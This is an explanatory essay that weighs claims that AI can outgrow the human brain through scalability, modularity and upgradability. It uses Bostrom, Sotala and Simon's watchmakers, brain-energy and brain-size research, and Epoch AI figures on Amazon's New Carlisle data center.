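# Scalability, modularity and upgradability: the structural advantages claimed for AI over the human brain

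## The argument that AI can grow and be improved in ways a brain cannot

Many forecasts of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) start from a comparison between the structure of a computer system and that of a brain. A company can add chips and memory to an AI system, rework one of its parts, or replace it with a better version. People cannot enlarge or replace their brains, and can change them only slowly, by learning. If ability depends on structure, machines that match people should soon surpass them.

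This argument lumps three properties together. A system is scalable if adding computing power or memory makes it more capable. It is modular if its parts affect each other little, so that an engineer can change one without remaking the rest. It is upgradable if it can be altered, or replaced with a better version, so that gains last and losses can be reversed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list with his permission. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers many of the same advantages, both for programs that engineers design and for "uploads", hypothetical human minds that run as software. Both men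 wrote before large language models existed and had no working example of the digital minds they described.

### The reasons behind the two lists

Bostrom begins by comparing humans with other apes. Their brains differ only slightly in volume and wiring, but humans have achieved vastly more. Computers allow far greater changes in both, so he thinks the consequences would probably be even more profound. The argument rests on a single comparison in which volume and wiring changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

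A human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, a number limited by the size of the skull and the body's energy supply. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its owner can connect it by cable to more capacity in another building, up to very distant physical limits. Human memory is limited too. People hold about four or five chunks of information in working memory at a time, and one estimate that Bostrom cites puts an adult's long-term store at about a billion bits, roughly a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone of the time held. A machine with a larger working memory might grasp at once relationships that people can only work through laboriously. Bostrom cautions, however, that a computer's memory chips and a person's working memory are not directly comparable, and that it is unclear whether anybody fills up long-term memory in a lifetime.

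Two of the software advantages Bostrom lists concern structure. The first is editability, which he says makes experiments easier. With a software emulation of a brain, a researcher could add neurons to one area of the cortex, or make them more excitable, and observe the effect, which would be far more difficult in a living brain. The second is the ability to add new modules and algorithms, which he explains using vision. Seeing takes a massive amount of computation but feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, while textbook geometry feels hard because it relies on general-purpose thinking. An artificial mind could have dedicated machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy.

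Sotala is more careful about what extra hardware can achieve. Gains in computing power have come increasingly from running many processors in parallel, which speeds up only the part of a job that can be divided among them. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program's work can run in parallel, then *n* processors make it faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With *f* at 0.95, a thousand processors yield a speed-up of just under 20, and no number of processors can yield more than 20. But Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that the divisible part of a problem is usually the part that grows as people add data. More processors can therefore handle a bigger problem, even if they may not finish the original one much sooner. For a mind, the result might be something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought in progress and more considerations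 in each decision. As evidence that this would increase intelligence, Sotala cites the correlation between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species.

A US presidential advisory council reported in 2010 that performance on a benchmark production-planning problem had improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is good evidence that algorithms can improve faster than hardware. However, the problem had an exact mathematical statement, and the designers of the algorithms could read them line by line.

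Sotala bases the case for newly designed mental modules, parts of a mind that specialise in one kind of information, on efficiency. A problem in its general form has endlessly many possible solutions, and a specialised module does better because it exploits the regularities of its own domain. He borrows the example of a "codic cortex" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Much as human vision recognises a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light, a codic cortex would recognise two differently written programs for the Fibonacci numbers as the same piece of code.

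The hardware advantages Sotala lists depend on hardware continuing to progress, and copying depends on having machines to run the copies. Nearly all the other advantages on his list depend on minds being sufficiently modifiable, and he leaves open whether they will be.

### What an AI system consists of

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which pass numbers forward through layers of simple units loosely inspired by neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection the number came along, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights and some other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, which hold what it has learned.

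A model's parameters are set through training rather than written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this training in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model for a particular purpose by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. The parameters ordinarily stay the same when somebody uses the finished model, a step that engineers call inference.

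A large language model is a network that reads and produces text as tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which might be split into three tokens. The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats the step. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. The model's parameters store what it learned in training, while the context window holds the current conversation or document. These are a little like a person's long-term and working memory, except that nothing passes from the window into the parameters unless somebody trains the model again.

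Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. An ordinary network does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token, so a model with 10 billion weights takes roughly 20 billion FLOP per token. Training takes about three times as much per token, because the algorithm must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. Training this model on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. This total is called the training compute, and the arithmetic required for each later use of the model is called the inference compute.

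A mixture-of-experts design lets a model grow without a proportional increase in the computation needed for each token. Some of its layers consist of many parallel blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. USCC mentions Qwen 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 512 experts, up from 128 in its predecessor. Despite the name, the experts are normally trained together, and nobody assigns each one a subject.

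The model runs within a harness, which is ordinary software that programmers write and can read. The harness feeds the model input, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components.

They cannot read the parameters in the same way. Anyone who has the file can overwrite any weight in it with one command, but it is difficult to know which weights to overwrite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. When Bostrom called digital minds editable, he meant that it is easy to try a change and observe the result. A neural network allows that, but it does not offer what the production-planning programmers had, a text in which they could see why the program worked and where it wasted time.

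### Modularity in Simon's sense

The relevant sense of "modularity" goes back to the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complex systems consist of parts within parts, and explained it with a story about two watchmakers. Some reference texts on superintelligence instead use "modularity" to mean that a computer's size or capacity can increase, which is scalability. By that definition, a warehouse of identical chips would be modular simply because it has room for more.

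Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them both. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to take a call, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first builds stable assemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 small assemblies per watch instead of one large one, but when he takes a call, he loses only his work on the current assembly.

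Suppose a call comes with probability *p* = 0.01 each time either man adds a part. Hora completes a ten-part assembly without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Tempus must complete 1,000 steps without interruption, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million, so he needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. He also loses 100 parts on average to each interruption, while Hora loses five. Simon multiplies the ratios, (1/111) × 20 × 20,000, and concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

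The estimate somewhat overstates Hora's advantage because it counts five parts for each assembly he starts, whether he completes it or loses it. Counting all the parts each man handles gives a ratio nearer 2,000. The ratio also depends heavily on *p*. With one call per thousand parts, the same count has Tempus taking only about one and a half times as long as Hora. The advantage of stable parts is therefore large when work often goes wrong, but shrinks to very little as errors become rare.

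Simon calls this property near-decomposability and makes it precise with an example about heat. A building has perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between its rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms, and after several days it is almost the same throughout the building. In a table of the rates of heat flow between cubicles, per degree of difference and grouped by room, the large values all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is small. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, while in the long run it depends on the others only in the aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the long-run changes.

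This is what an engineer needs from a modular system, because it allows changes inside one part with only a faint or averaged effect on the others. It also makes modularity a matter of degree, since someone has to choose how small ε must be. The watchmakers assemble watches but do not improve them. Simon (2002), in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, considered improvement in living things. He explained why nearly decomposable structure is so common among multicelled organisms by how quickly mutation and natural selection improve the organisms that have it.

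Paul Cilliers, a complexity theorist who introduced a reprint of the 1962 paper, thought Simon a little optimistic. He argued that real systems have nonlinear connections that cut across the hierarchy, so a weak connection can have a strong effect. He preferred to see complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable. His objection applies to neural networks, where in the simplest design every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, and a small change in an early layer can alter everything after it. A diagram with separate boxes is therefore poor evidence that such a network is modular. Testing for modularity requires changing one component and measuring the effect on the others.

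### How the three claims come apart

None of the three properties guarantees the others. Hora's watch is modular, but adding a thousand parts would not make it keep better time. Tempus's watch is not modular, yet its owner can still upgrade by buying a better one. A neural network can be easy to enlarge but hard to edit, since its developer can train a bigger one by the same method without knowing what any single weight does. The harness is closer to the reverse. A programmer can rewrite part of it in an afternoon, but running it on more chips adds almost nothing to what it can do.

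Replacing a whole model does not require understanding its parts, but it does require a way to undo the change. Software seems to have a clear advantage here, because a company that keeps the old file can restore the old model. However, this depends on who holds the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them for anyone to download.

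Both lists also include speed and copying, but a system could have either advantage even if nobody could enlarge or edit it. A faster mind of the same design reaches the same answers sooner, and copying produces more minds of the same ability. Bostrom compares neurons, which peak at about 200 signals a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second. The owner of one capable program can make as many copies as the hardware will hold, while a new human takes decades to raise and educate.

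In practice, these advantages use the same chips. A company with twice the hardware can serve twice as many customers, return answers faster, train a larger model, or let the existing model compute for longer on each question. Only the last two are scalability in the sense used here. Since January 2025, capability gains have come more from extra computing when a model is used, and from refinements after pre-training, than from increases in model size alone. Copying can also help with upgrades. Sotala imagines a mind that makes thousands of copies of itself, tries a different modification on each, tests them at length and deletes the failures.

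### What each claim has to show

A structural difference is an advantage only if someone can make the change it allows, the change raises ability, and the gain outweighs the drawbacks. The lists support the first condition best and the other two much less, partly because there was little to measure in 2012 and 2014.

People build larger computers every year, but it is less clear that ability rises with size. Bostrom himself notes that the human brain is only a fifth the size of a sperm whale's, which suggests that size alone does not produce ability. A forecaster needs a measured relation between the resources that go in and the ability that comes out, and must also account for cost. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the thousandth processor costs as much as the tenth but, under Amdahl's law, may add almost nothing.

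The claim that AI is modular requires that an engineer can change one part while the rest keeps working, and that improving the part improves the whole system. Modularity has a less visible drawback: parts that barely affect each other can't help each other much, so a network trained with no limits on its internal connections may outperform one whose parts had to be kept separate.

An upgrade has to perform better on the tasks people need and still do what the old version did well. This is hard to establish before release because test results do not reliably predict later usefulness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A developer may therefore learn only after release that a change made things worse, and the expense of detecting and reversing it reduces the benefit of upgrading.

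A fair comparison must also take into account that humans do not work as isolated brains. Sotala grants that organisations gain some of the benefit of parallel power by adding members, although they lose efficiency as they grow and cannot design new mental modules. An advantage that passes every part of the test may also be too small, or of the wrong kind, to support the conclusion drawn from it. John Danaher made this complaint in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on Sotala's survey. He found the case for machine advantages reasonably powerful, but thought it needed more work before it could support the idea that AI systems could design ever better successors.

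## The human brain: what limits its size

Bostrom's claim that skull size and energy supply limit the human brain is plainly true of an individual, implants aside. It is less clearly true of the species, because skulls and diets can also change. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) estimates that the brains of human ancestors tripled in volume over about 2.5 million years, and their skulls grew to match. Skull size and metabolism would rule out a further increase only if a larger brain needed more energy than people could supply, or a head too large to be born. Biologists have studied both limits, which are weaker than they first appear.

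### The energy cost of a neuron

Biologists used to assume that larger brains have larger neurons, each of which uses more energy. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested this on mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. She multiplied published measurements of glucose use per gram of brain in awake animals by brain mass. Her neuron counts came from a method that dissolves brain tissue in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain. Researchers count the nuclei in a sample under a microscope and use a stain that marks neurons to find what share are neuronal.

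The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain (86 billion against 71 million), but each neuron uses nearly the same amount of glucose. Across the six species compared, the highest glucose use per neuron was only 1.4 times the lowest, and the differences did not follow brain size. On average, a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day, so a human brain needs about 516 kcal a day. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but takes about 20% of its energy. Herculano-Houzel attributes this large share, which had seemed to need a special explanation, simply to the number of neurons humans have.

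The average of 6 kcal per billion neurons comes from only six species, all of them rodents or primates. Energy use also differs greatly within the brain. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head that contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. The average therefore applies only to brains with the usual proportions of cortical and cerebellar neurons.

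A brain with twice as many neurons (172 billion) in the same proportions would use about 1,030 kcal a day, 516 more than an ordinary brain. In studies that Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) compiled in *Take it to the limit*, non-pregnant women used between 2,063 and 2,480 kcal a day on average. The larger brain would raise their needs by a fifth to a quarter, and people with plenty of food could eat that much more.

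A larger brain is harder to fuel for an animal that has to find its food. Orangutans feed for four to five hours a day, yet lose weight in months when fruit is scarce. Herculano-Houzel estimates that an orangutan's brain has about 30 billion neurons and needs 180 kcal a day, so doubling it would require another 180 kcal a day, even in months when the animal already eats too little. She suggests that human ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food quicker to eat and increases the energy people get from it.

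Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, dispute this. They accept the cost of 6 kcal per billion neurons and add it to the cost of running the rest of a moderately active body:

daily energy need in kcal ≈ 103 × *M*^0.75 + 6 × *N*

Here *M* is the mass of the body without the brain, in kilograms, and *N* is the number of neurons in billions. By this formula, a 70 kg person with an ordinary brain needs about 3,000 kcal a day, and the same person with a doubled brain needs about 3,500. A forager who gathers 500 kcal an hour would have to work seven hours a day with the doubled brain instead of six. At 250 kcal an hour, a forager with an ordinary brain would have to work twelve. Foraging efficiency therefore matters much more than brain size.

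The earlier model behind the cooking hypothesis tied hourly food intake to body mass, using data on ten living primates that eat mostly plants. Cornélio and colleagues let intake vary freely because human ancestors also ate meat, and this choice explains much of the disagreement. The archaeological record supports them. The oldest site they consider strong evidence of controlled fire, in Israel, is about 790,000 years old, but *Homo ergaster*, an early human species that lived between about 1.9 and 1 million years ago, already had a brain of 800 to 880 cm³, about twice the size of a chimpanzee's.

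Herculano-Houzel infers that waking neurons already run close to the limit of their energy supply, so eating more would not let people get more out of them. The evidence is that looking at a moving or flashing image raises energy production in the visual cortex by only 8 to 12%, while anaesthesia that causes unconsciousness lowers the brain's use of glucose or oxygen by about 45%.

### Why estimates range from 15 to 25 watts

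A brain that uses 516 kcal a day runs on 25 watts (about 2.16 million joules over 86,400 seconds). Many sources give 20 watts, and Hofman gives 15. Most of this gap comes from how each figure is calculated.

Herculano-Houzel's 516 kcal relies on the average for all six species. Her measurement for humans alone, 468 micromoles of glucose a minute, is equivalent to about 485 kcal a day, or 23 to 24 watts. Both calculations assume that the brain burns all the glucose it takes in. Oxygen use is a better guide to how much it burns, and her figure of 52.8 millilitres a minute implies only about 18 watts. The brain in her data weighed 1,509 grams. Hofman gives 1,350 grams for a human brain, which would use about 16 watts at the same rate of oxygen use per gram.

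Another common estimate assumes that the brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, but the result depends on whether that means the body at rest or over a normal day. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a 70 kg male uses 1,621 kcal a day at rest, and a fifth of this is about 16 watts. With moderate activity he uses 1.55 times as much, and a fifth of that is about 24 watts. Twenty watts is a reasonable round number, since nobody has established the brain's power use to within a few watts.

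### Heat and blood supply

Hofman concludes that neither heat nor energy is likely to be the main obstacle to a larger brain. The brain sits in a well-insulated cavity, but blood carries its heat away, so cooling depends on blood flow rather than on the head's surface area. A larger brain would need cooler blood or a faster flow. Blood vessels take up only about 4% of the human brain's volume, and Hofman thinks the heart and arteries could evolve to deliver more blood at higher pressure. He cites a 1995 online analysis by Peter Cochrane and two co-authors, according to which heat and metabolism alone are unlikely to limit the brain until it is at least ten times its present size.

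This seems to contradict Herculano-Houzel, who regards energy as a tighter constraint on brain evolution than biologists had thought. But Hofman is considering how much energy a body could supply to the brain, rather than how much food an animal could find. At Herculano-Houzel's rate per neuron, a brain ten times the present size would need over 5,000 kcal a day, more than twice the total energy use of most of the women in Cordey and colleagues' studies. A circulatory system might be able to deliver that much energy, but a forager probably could not find enough food to provide it. For people who can buy food, the relevant limit is how much the body can supply.

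### How wiring limits a larger brain

Hofman argues that the connections between neurons limit the brain's size. If every unit in a network had a separate fibre to every other unit, *U* units would need *U*(*U* − 1) fibres. Ten units would need 90 fibres and twenty would need 380, so doubling the units would more than quadruple the number of fibres.

The neurons of the cortex form clusters, and Hofman estimates that each cluster in a human brain connects to about a thousand others. A signal can get from any cluster to any other in about two steps, because some of the fibres are long-distance shortcuts. But a larger brain needs disproportionately more of these fibres to keep its paths that short. Humans have about three times as many processing units in the cortex as rhesus monkeys, but six times as many insulated long-distance fibres.

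The brain's long fibres take up a larger share of its volume as brains get bigger. These fibres, most of them wrapped in a fatty insulator called myelin, make up the white matter, while grey matter consists mainly of cell bodies and their local connections. Hofman compared the two across monkeys, apes and humans. Grey matter grows roughly in proportion to brain volume, but white matter grows as brain volume to the power of 1.24, so it increases by a factor of almost 2.4 when the brain doubles in size. White matter makes up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about a third in a human. By extrapolation, it would make up about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cm³.

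The time signals take to cross the brain is a second constraint on its size. A brain with twice the volume and the same shape is about 26% longer in every direction, so signals travelling at the same speed take about 26% longer to cross it. Thicker fibres with more myelin carry signals faster, and the fastest cross the human cortex in one to five milliseconds. But these fibres take up more room, which makes the brain larger and the distances longer.

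Folding helps by bringing distant parts of the cortex closer together. If a mouse's brain grew to human size without changing shape, its cortex would have an area of about 480 cm². A human cortex has about 2,000 cm² because it is deeply folded. But tighter folding narrows each ridge, leaving a smaller opening for fibres to pass between the ridge and the white matter beneath. John Prothero and John Sundsten modelled this limit in 1984 and found that the total area of these openings would peak in a brain of about 2,800 cm³ and be smaller in larger brains.

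In Hofman's model, the brain's processing power peaks at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times the present human volume. He argues that a brain larger than this would have more cortical neurons but would be worse at combining their work.

Large brains can rely less on long connections by doing more of their processing locally. Hofman notes that larger brains have more distinct areas, and suggests that this may also explain why functions such as language settle mainly in one half of the brain, where signals travel shorter distances. In Simon's terms, a brain has to become more nearly decomposable as it grows. This produces some modularity, but it comes from a shortage of wiring and does not make the parts easier to replace.

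The figure of 3,500 cm³ comes from a model. Humans have the largest brains of any living primate, so Hofman is extending his curves to more than twice the size of the largest brain he has data for. In his model, the volume left for everything outside the cortex, such as the cerebellum and the brain stem, peaks at 3,500 cm³. Hofman treats this as the point at which the whole brain works best, which is plausible but requires a further assumption, because the model does not calculate processing power directly. He also assumes that the basic layout stays the same, but concedes that evolution could produce new structures or more specialised areas. The sperm whale's brain, which has a different layout, is larger than 3,500 cm³.

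Cochrane and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They modelled how much information a human-type brain could process per second, given the number of its connections and the speed of its signals. In their model, performance peaks at about twice the present volume, and the human brain falls 20 to 30% below that peak. If that is right, scaling up the brain would bring steeply diminishing returns, because a brain of twice the size would process only about 25 to 43% more information per second while using roughly twice the energy.

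### The dispute over the birth canal

A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which looks like a much harder limit than any of these. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this problem the "obstetrical dilemma". Walking on two legs favoured a compact pelvis, while a growing brain required a roomy one. He thought evolution had resolved the conflict through earlier birth, with much of the baby's brain growth still to come.

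Human newborns have unusually undeveloped brains. Cordey and colleagues note that their brains are about 28% of the size of their mothers', compared with an average of 43% in other primates. A human brain therefore grows to about three and a half times its size at birth. The mother's pelvis limits the size of the newborn's head, and affects the size of the adult brain only by affecting how much growth must happen after birth.

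Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2012, that the mother's metabolism sets the limit. A pregnant woman can sustain only a certain rate of energy use, which they put at about 2.1 times her resting rate before pregnancy. The fetus needs more energy every week, and labour begins when its needs would take her past that rate. On this account, babies would be born at about the same stage even if women had wider hips.

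The proposed ceiling of 2.1 times the resting rate came from a single study of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues pooled 12 studies with 303 women from eight countries, and found that average energy use exceeded that ceiling in a third of the studies. On average, it kept rising until birth without levelling off. They also calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kg at 40 weeks, far more than most newborns, for its own energy needs to trigger labour at that ceiling. Although the studies used different methods and some were tiny, with as few as six women, this is strong evidence against a fixed ceiling of 2.1. It leaves open whether a mother's energy supply has some weaker influence on the timing of birth.

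Washburn's account has problems too, because it is hard to show that wide hips make walking inefficient. In 2015, Anna Warrener and colleagues measured young adults walking and running and found no relation between hip width and energy use. In *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023), Grunstra, Betti and colleagues defend a broader version of the hypothesis. They reanalysed data from another group's computer model of 23 women's movements and found that wider hips went with slightly higher energy use, even after allowing for body mass, height and speed. They also point out that a wider birth canal makes the pelvic floor more likely to fail. This layer of muscle and connective tissue holds up the organs above it, and its failure can cause incontinence or let organs slip out of place.

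Grunstra and colleagues explain why evolution has not removed the danger of birth. The risk to the pelvic floor rises gradually as the birth canal gets wider, but a canal slightly too narrow for the baby can kill both mother and child. A population has the most surviving offspring at an average width that still leaves a few women with a canal that is too small. This argument depends on a mathematical model, not direct observation. Martin Haeusler and Nicole Webb co-wrote both this paper and the study that rejected the metabolic ceiling, so the two are not independent.

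Fossils now offer some support for the idea that the pelvic floor matters more than walking. Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, digitally reconstructed the pelvis of a Neanderthal woman from Spain and that of an infant from Syria. They compared the woman's pelvis with those of two other adult Neanderthals and 112 modern people. Women had larger birth canals than men by a similar margin in both species. But the parts of the pelvis that matter for movement differed markedly between the species, so the demands of birth and walking seem to have been fairly separate.

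Among the modern people in the sample, women had larger birth canals without having hip joints set further apart, because their joints were smaller and their bone more slender. This removes the main reason for thinking that a wider canal would make walking less efficient. The Neanderthal evidence is weaker, since it comes from only two women and one man, and the researchers had to rebuild missing or distorted bone.

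Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, questioned whether human birth is exceptional. Textbooks still reproduce a diagram, based on measurements from the 1940s, that shows human babies barely fitting through the pelvis while other primates have plenty of room. Those measurements relied on landmarks that mark the tightest point in humans but not in other species. The team scanned 130 female pelves from 29 species and located the tightest part of each birth canal's entrance. For the other primates, the opening was on average 11% smaller than the old method suggested.

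Humans still had the tightest fit between the newborn's head and the mother's pelvis of any ape, but several smaller primates had a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head is larger than the bony opening. Birth is possible because the baby comes out face first, which presents a smaller cross-section, and because the mother's ligaments loosen and her hip bones briefly separate, doubling the area of the opening. These births are risky, and in one captive colony 16% of the infants were stillborn. But squirrel monkeys show that a species can evolve newborn heads too large for the pelvis at rest.

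Hofman thinks the pelvis is unlikely to limit the size of the human brain, since more of the brain's growth could happen after birth. If the adult brain doubled in size and newborns' heads stayed as they are, the brain would have to grow about sevenfold after birth. That would probably mean a longer childhood and more years of dependence on parents, which would be a considerable burden but not an anatomical barrier.

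### Whether a larger brain is a more capable one

The limit on the brain's size matters mainly if a larger brain would make people more intelligent. Sotala argues that extra hardware would increase intelligence, based partly on the correlation between brain size and intelligence, which researchers can now measure in living people with brain scans.

Brain volume has a real but small correlation with intelligence test scores. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* contrasts this with an earlier estimate of 0.33 and attributes part of the drop to publication bias, since researchers had reported strong correlations more often than weak ones. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found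 a correlation of 0.19 in a single sample of 13,608 people, using a problem-solving test that depends little on prior knowledge.

Other estimates are higher. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 middle-aged and older people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. It also cites a reanalysis of the 2015 data that found 0.31 among healthy adults, rising to 0.39 in the studies with the best intelligence tests. Short or unreliable tests add noise to the scores, which makes correlations look weaker than they are.

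The most thorough review of the link between brain volume and IQ is *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), which covers 86 studies with over 26,000 people. Earlier reviews had reached very different figures, so Pietschnig and colleagues analysed the data in many ways to see how much the result depended on the method. They again found a positive correlation.

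With a correlation of 0.24, differences in brain volume account for about 6% of the variation in test scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score less than four IQ points above average. Even at 0.39, brain volume would account for only about 15%. A correlation also does not show that the extra volume causes the higher scores. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ very little, if at all, in average intelligence. These figures also can't be extrapolated to a brain twice the normal size, which would be far outside the range the studies covered.

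Comparisons between species, such as Bostrom's with the sperm whale, suggest that volume matters even less. One explanation for why elephants and whales do not outthink humans is the number of neurons in the cortex. Szegedi, Douida and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, put the human number at about 16 billion, the highest recorded in any mammal, and state that elephants and whales have fewer despite their heavier brains.

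A large brain can have surprisingly few neurons, depending on the kind of animal. As rodent brains get larger, their neurons get larger and more widely spaced, while in primates the neurons stay about the same size. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a rodent brain as large as a human one would have about a tenth as many neurons. The capybara, a rodent as heavy as a large dog, has about 1.5 billion neurons in its brain, no more than an owl monkey that weighs about a kilogram.

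This explanation is not settled. Counts of cortical neurons in whales vary with the method, and some researchers have reported higher counts in certain species than in humans. There is also no test of reasoning that would be fair to both a person and a whale. Humans have hands, language and the accumulated knowledge of earlier generations, which neuron counts don't measure. The comparison between species therefore gives Sotala's argument only limited support. Extra brain tissue may well increase intelligence, but how much seems to depend heavily on how the brain is built.

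## The New Carlisle data center: adding computers and making them work as one

The owner of a data center can keep adding buildings full of chips, while nobody can add billions of neurons to a living person. Amazon has done this in New Carlisle, Indiana, at a site used by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, 470,000 in December and 690,000 in March 2026. One H100 equivalent is the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, so these figures are not the number of chips at the site.

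New Carlisle's computing capacity has doubled about every seven and a half months, nearly as fast as the record for a single site. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and New Carlisle has held it three times in that period. The record rose from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Some of this growth comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, so the largest sites have gained roughly 40% a year in computing per watt.

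Epoch AI's figures conflict on whether New Carlisle is still the largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2, a Memphis, Tennessee, site owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, is second with 946 MW. The summary of Epoch AI's database also gives 1,037 MW for New Carlisle, but 1,246 MW for Colossus 2. The higher figure for Colossus 2 is probably newer, since Epoch last updated the database on 23 November.

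Colossus 2 clearly has the most computing capacity, with 1,475,000 H100 equivalents. New Carlisle has 818,000 and comes third, behind OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The order by power is much less certain. Epoch infers power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, or from the number of chips if it knows that number, and expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. New Carlisle's power could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW, a range that includes both figures for Colossus 2.

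### Enough power for 50 million brains

A human brain runs on 15 to 25 watts, so the site's capacity of 1,037 MW would power between 41 and 69 million brains. Epoch says data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, which would lower the range to between 25 and 55 million. The 1,037 MW covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add about 20% at sites run by companies like Amazon.

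The ratio shows how far an AI system's power supply can exceed a human body's. It doesn't show that New Carlisle can do as much thinking as 50 million people, because it leaves out how much useful work a chip or a neuron does per watt. If Amazon's chips needed twice as much power for the same arithmetic, the ratio would double without making the site more capable. Power is a poor guide to computing capacity even when comparing data centers. On Epoch's latest figures, Colossus 2 has 1.8 times New Carlisle's computing capacity but only 1.2 times its power.

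The comparison also treats the site as one system. Epoch points out that a data center can run many jobs at once or divide its chips among several users. If a million chips each work on a separate question, they are more like a million workers than one large brain.

### Electricity, chips, money and time

A data center needs a lot of electricity in one place. In the United States, requests to connect 200 MW or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's October 2025 report *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Some companies generate their own electricity in the meantime, but Epoch knew of no AI data center that planned to generate more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW) off the grid. Transmission is also a limit, since the country's highest-capacity power corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

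Under current plans, Epoch expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW in 2028, less than double its present capacity. The largest planned site Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the same year.

Epoch found in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that building at this scale takes 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. Schedules can slip. In that announcement, Epoch expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027, but its 2026 ranking lists the second quarter of 2028.

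Epoch put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate New Carlisle would have cost about $46 billion, although Amazon may pay less for chips it designs itself. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In June 2026 Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would have to draw on savings or raise outside money. This need not stop them soon, and Epoch concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

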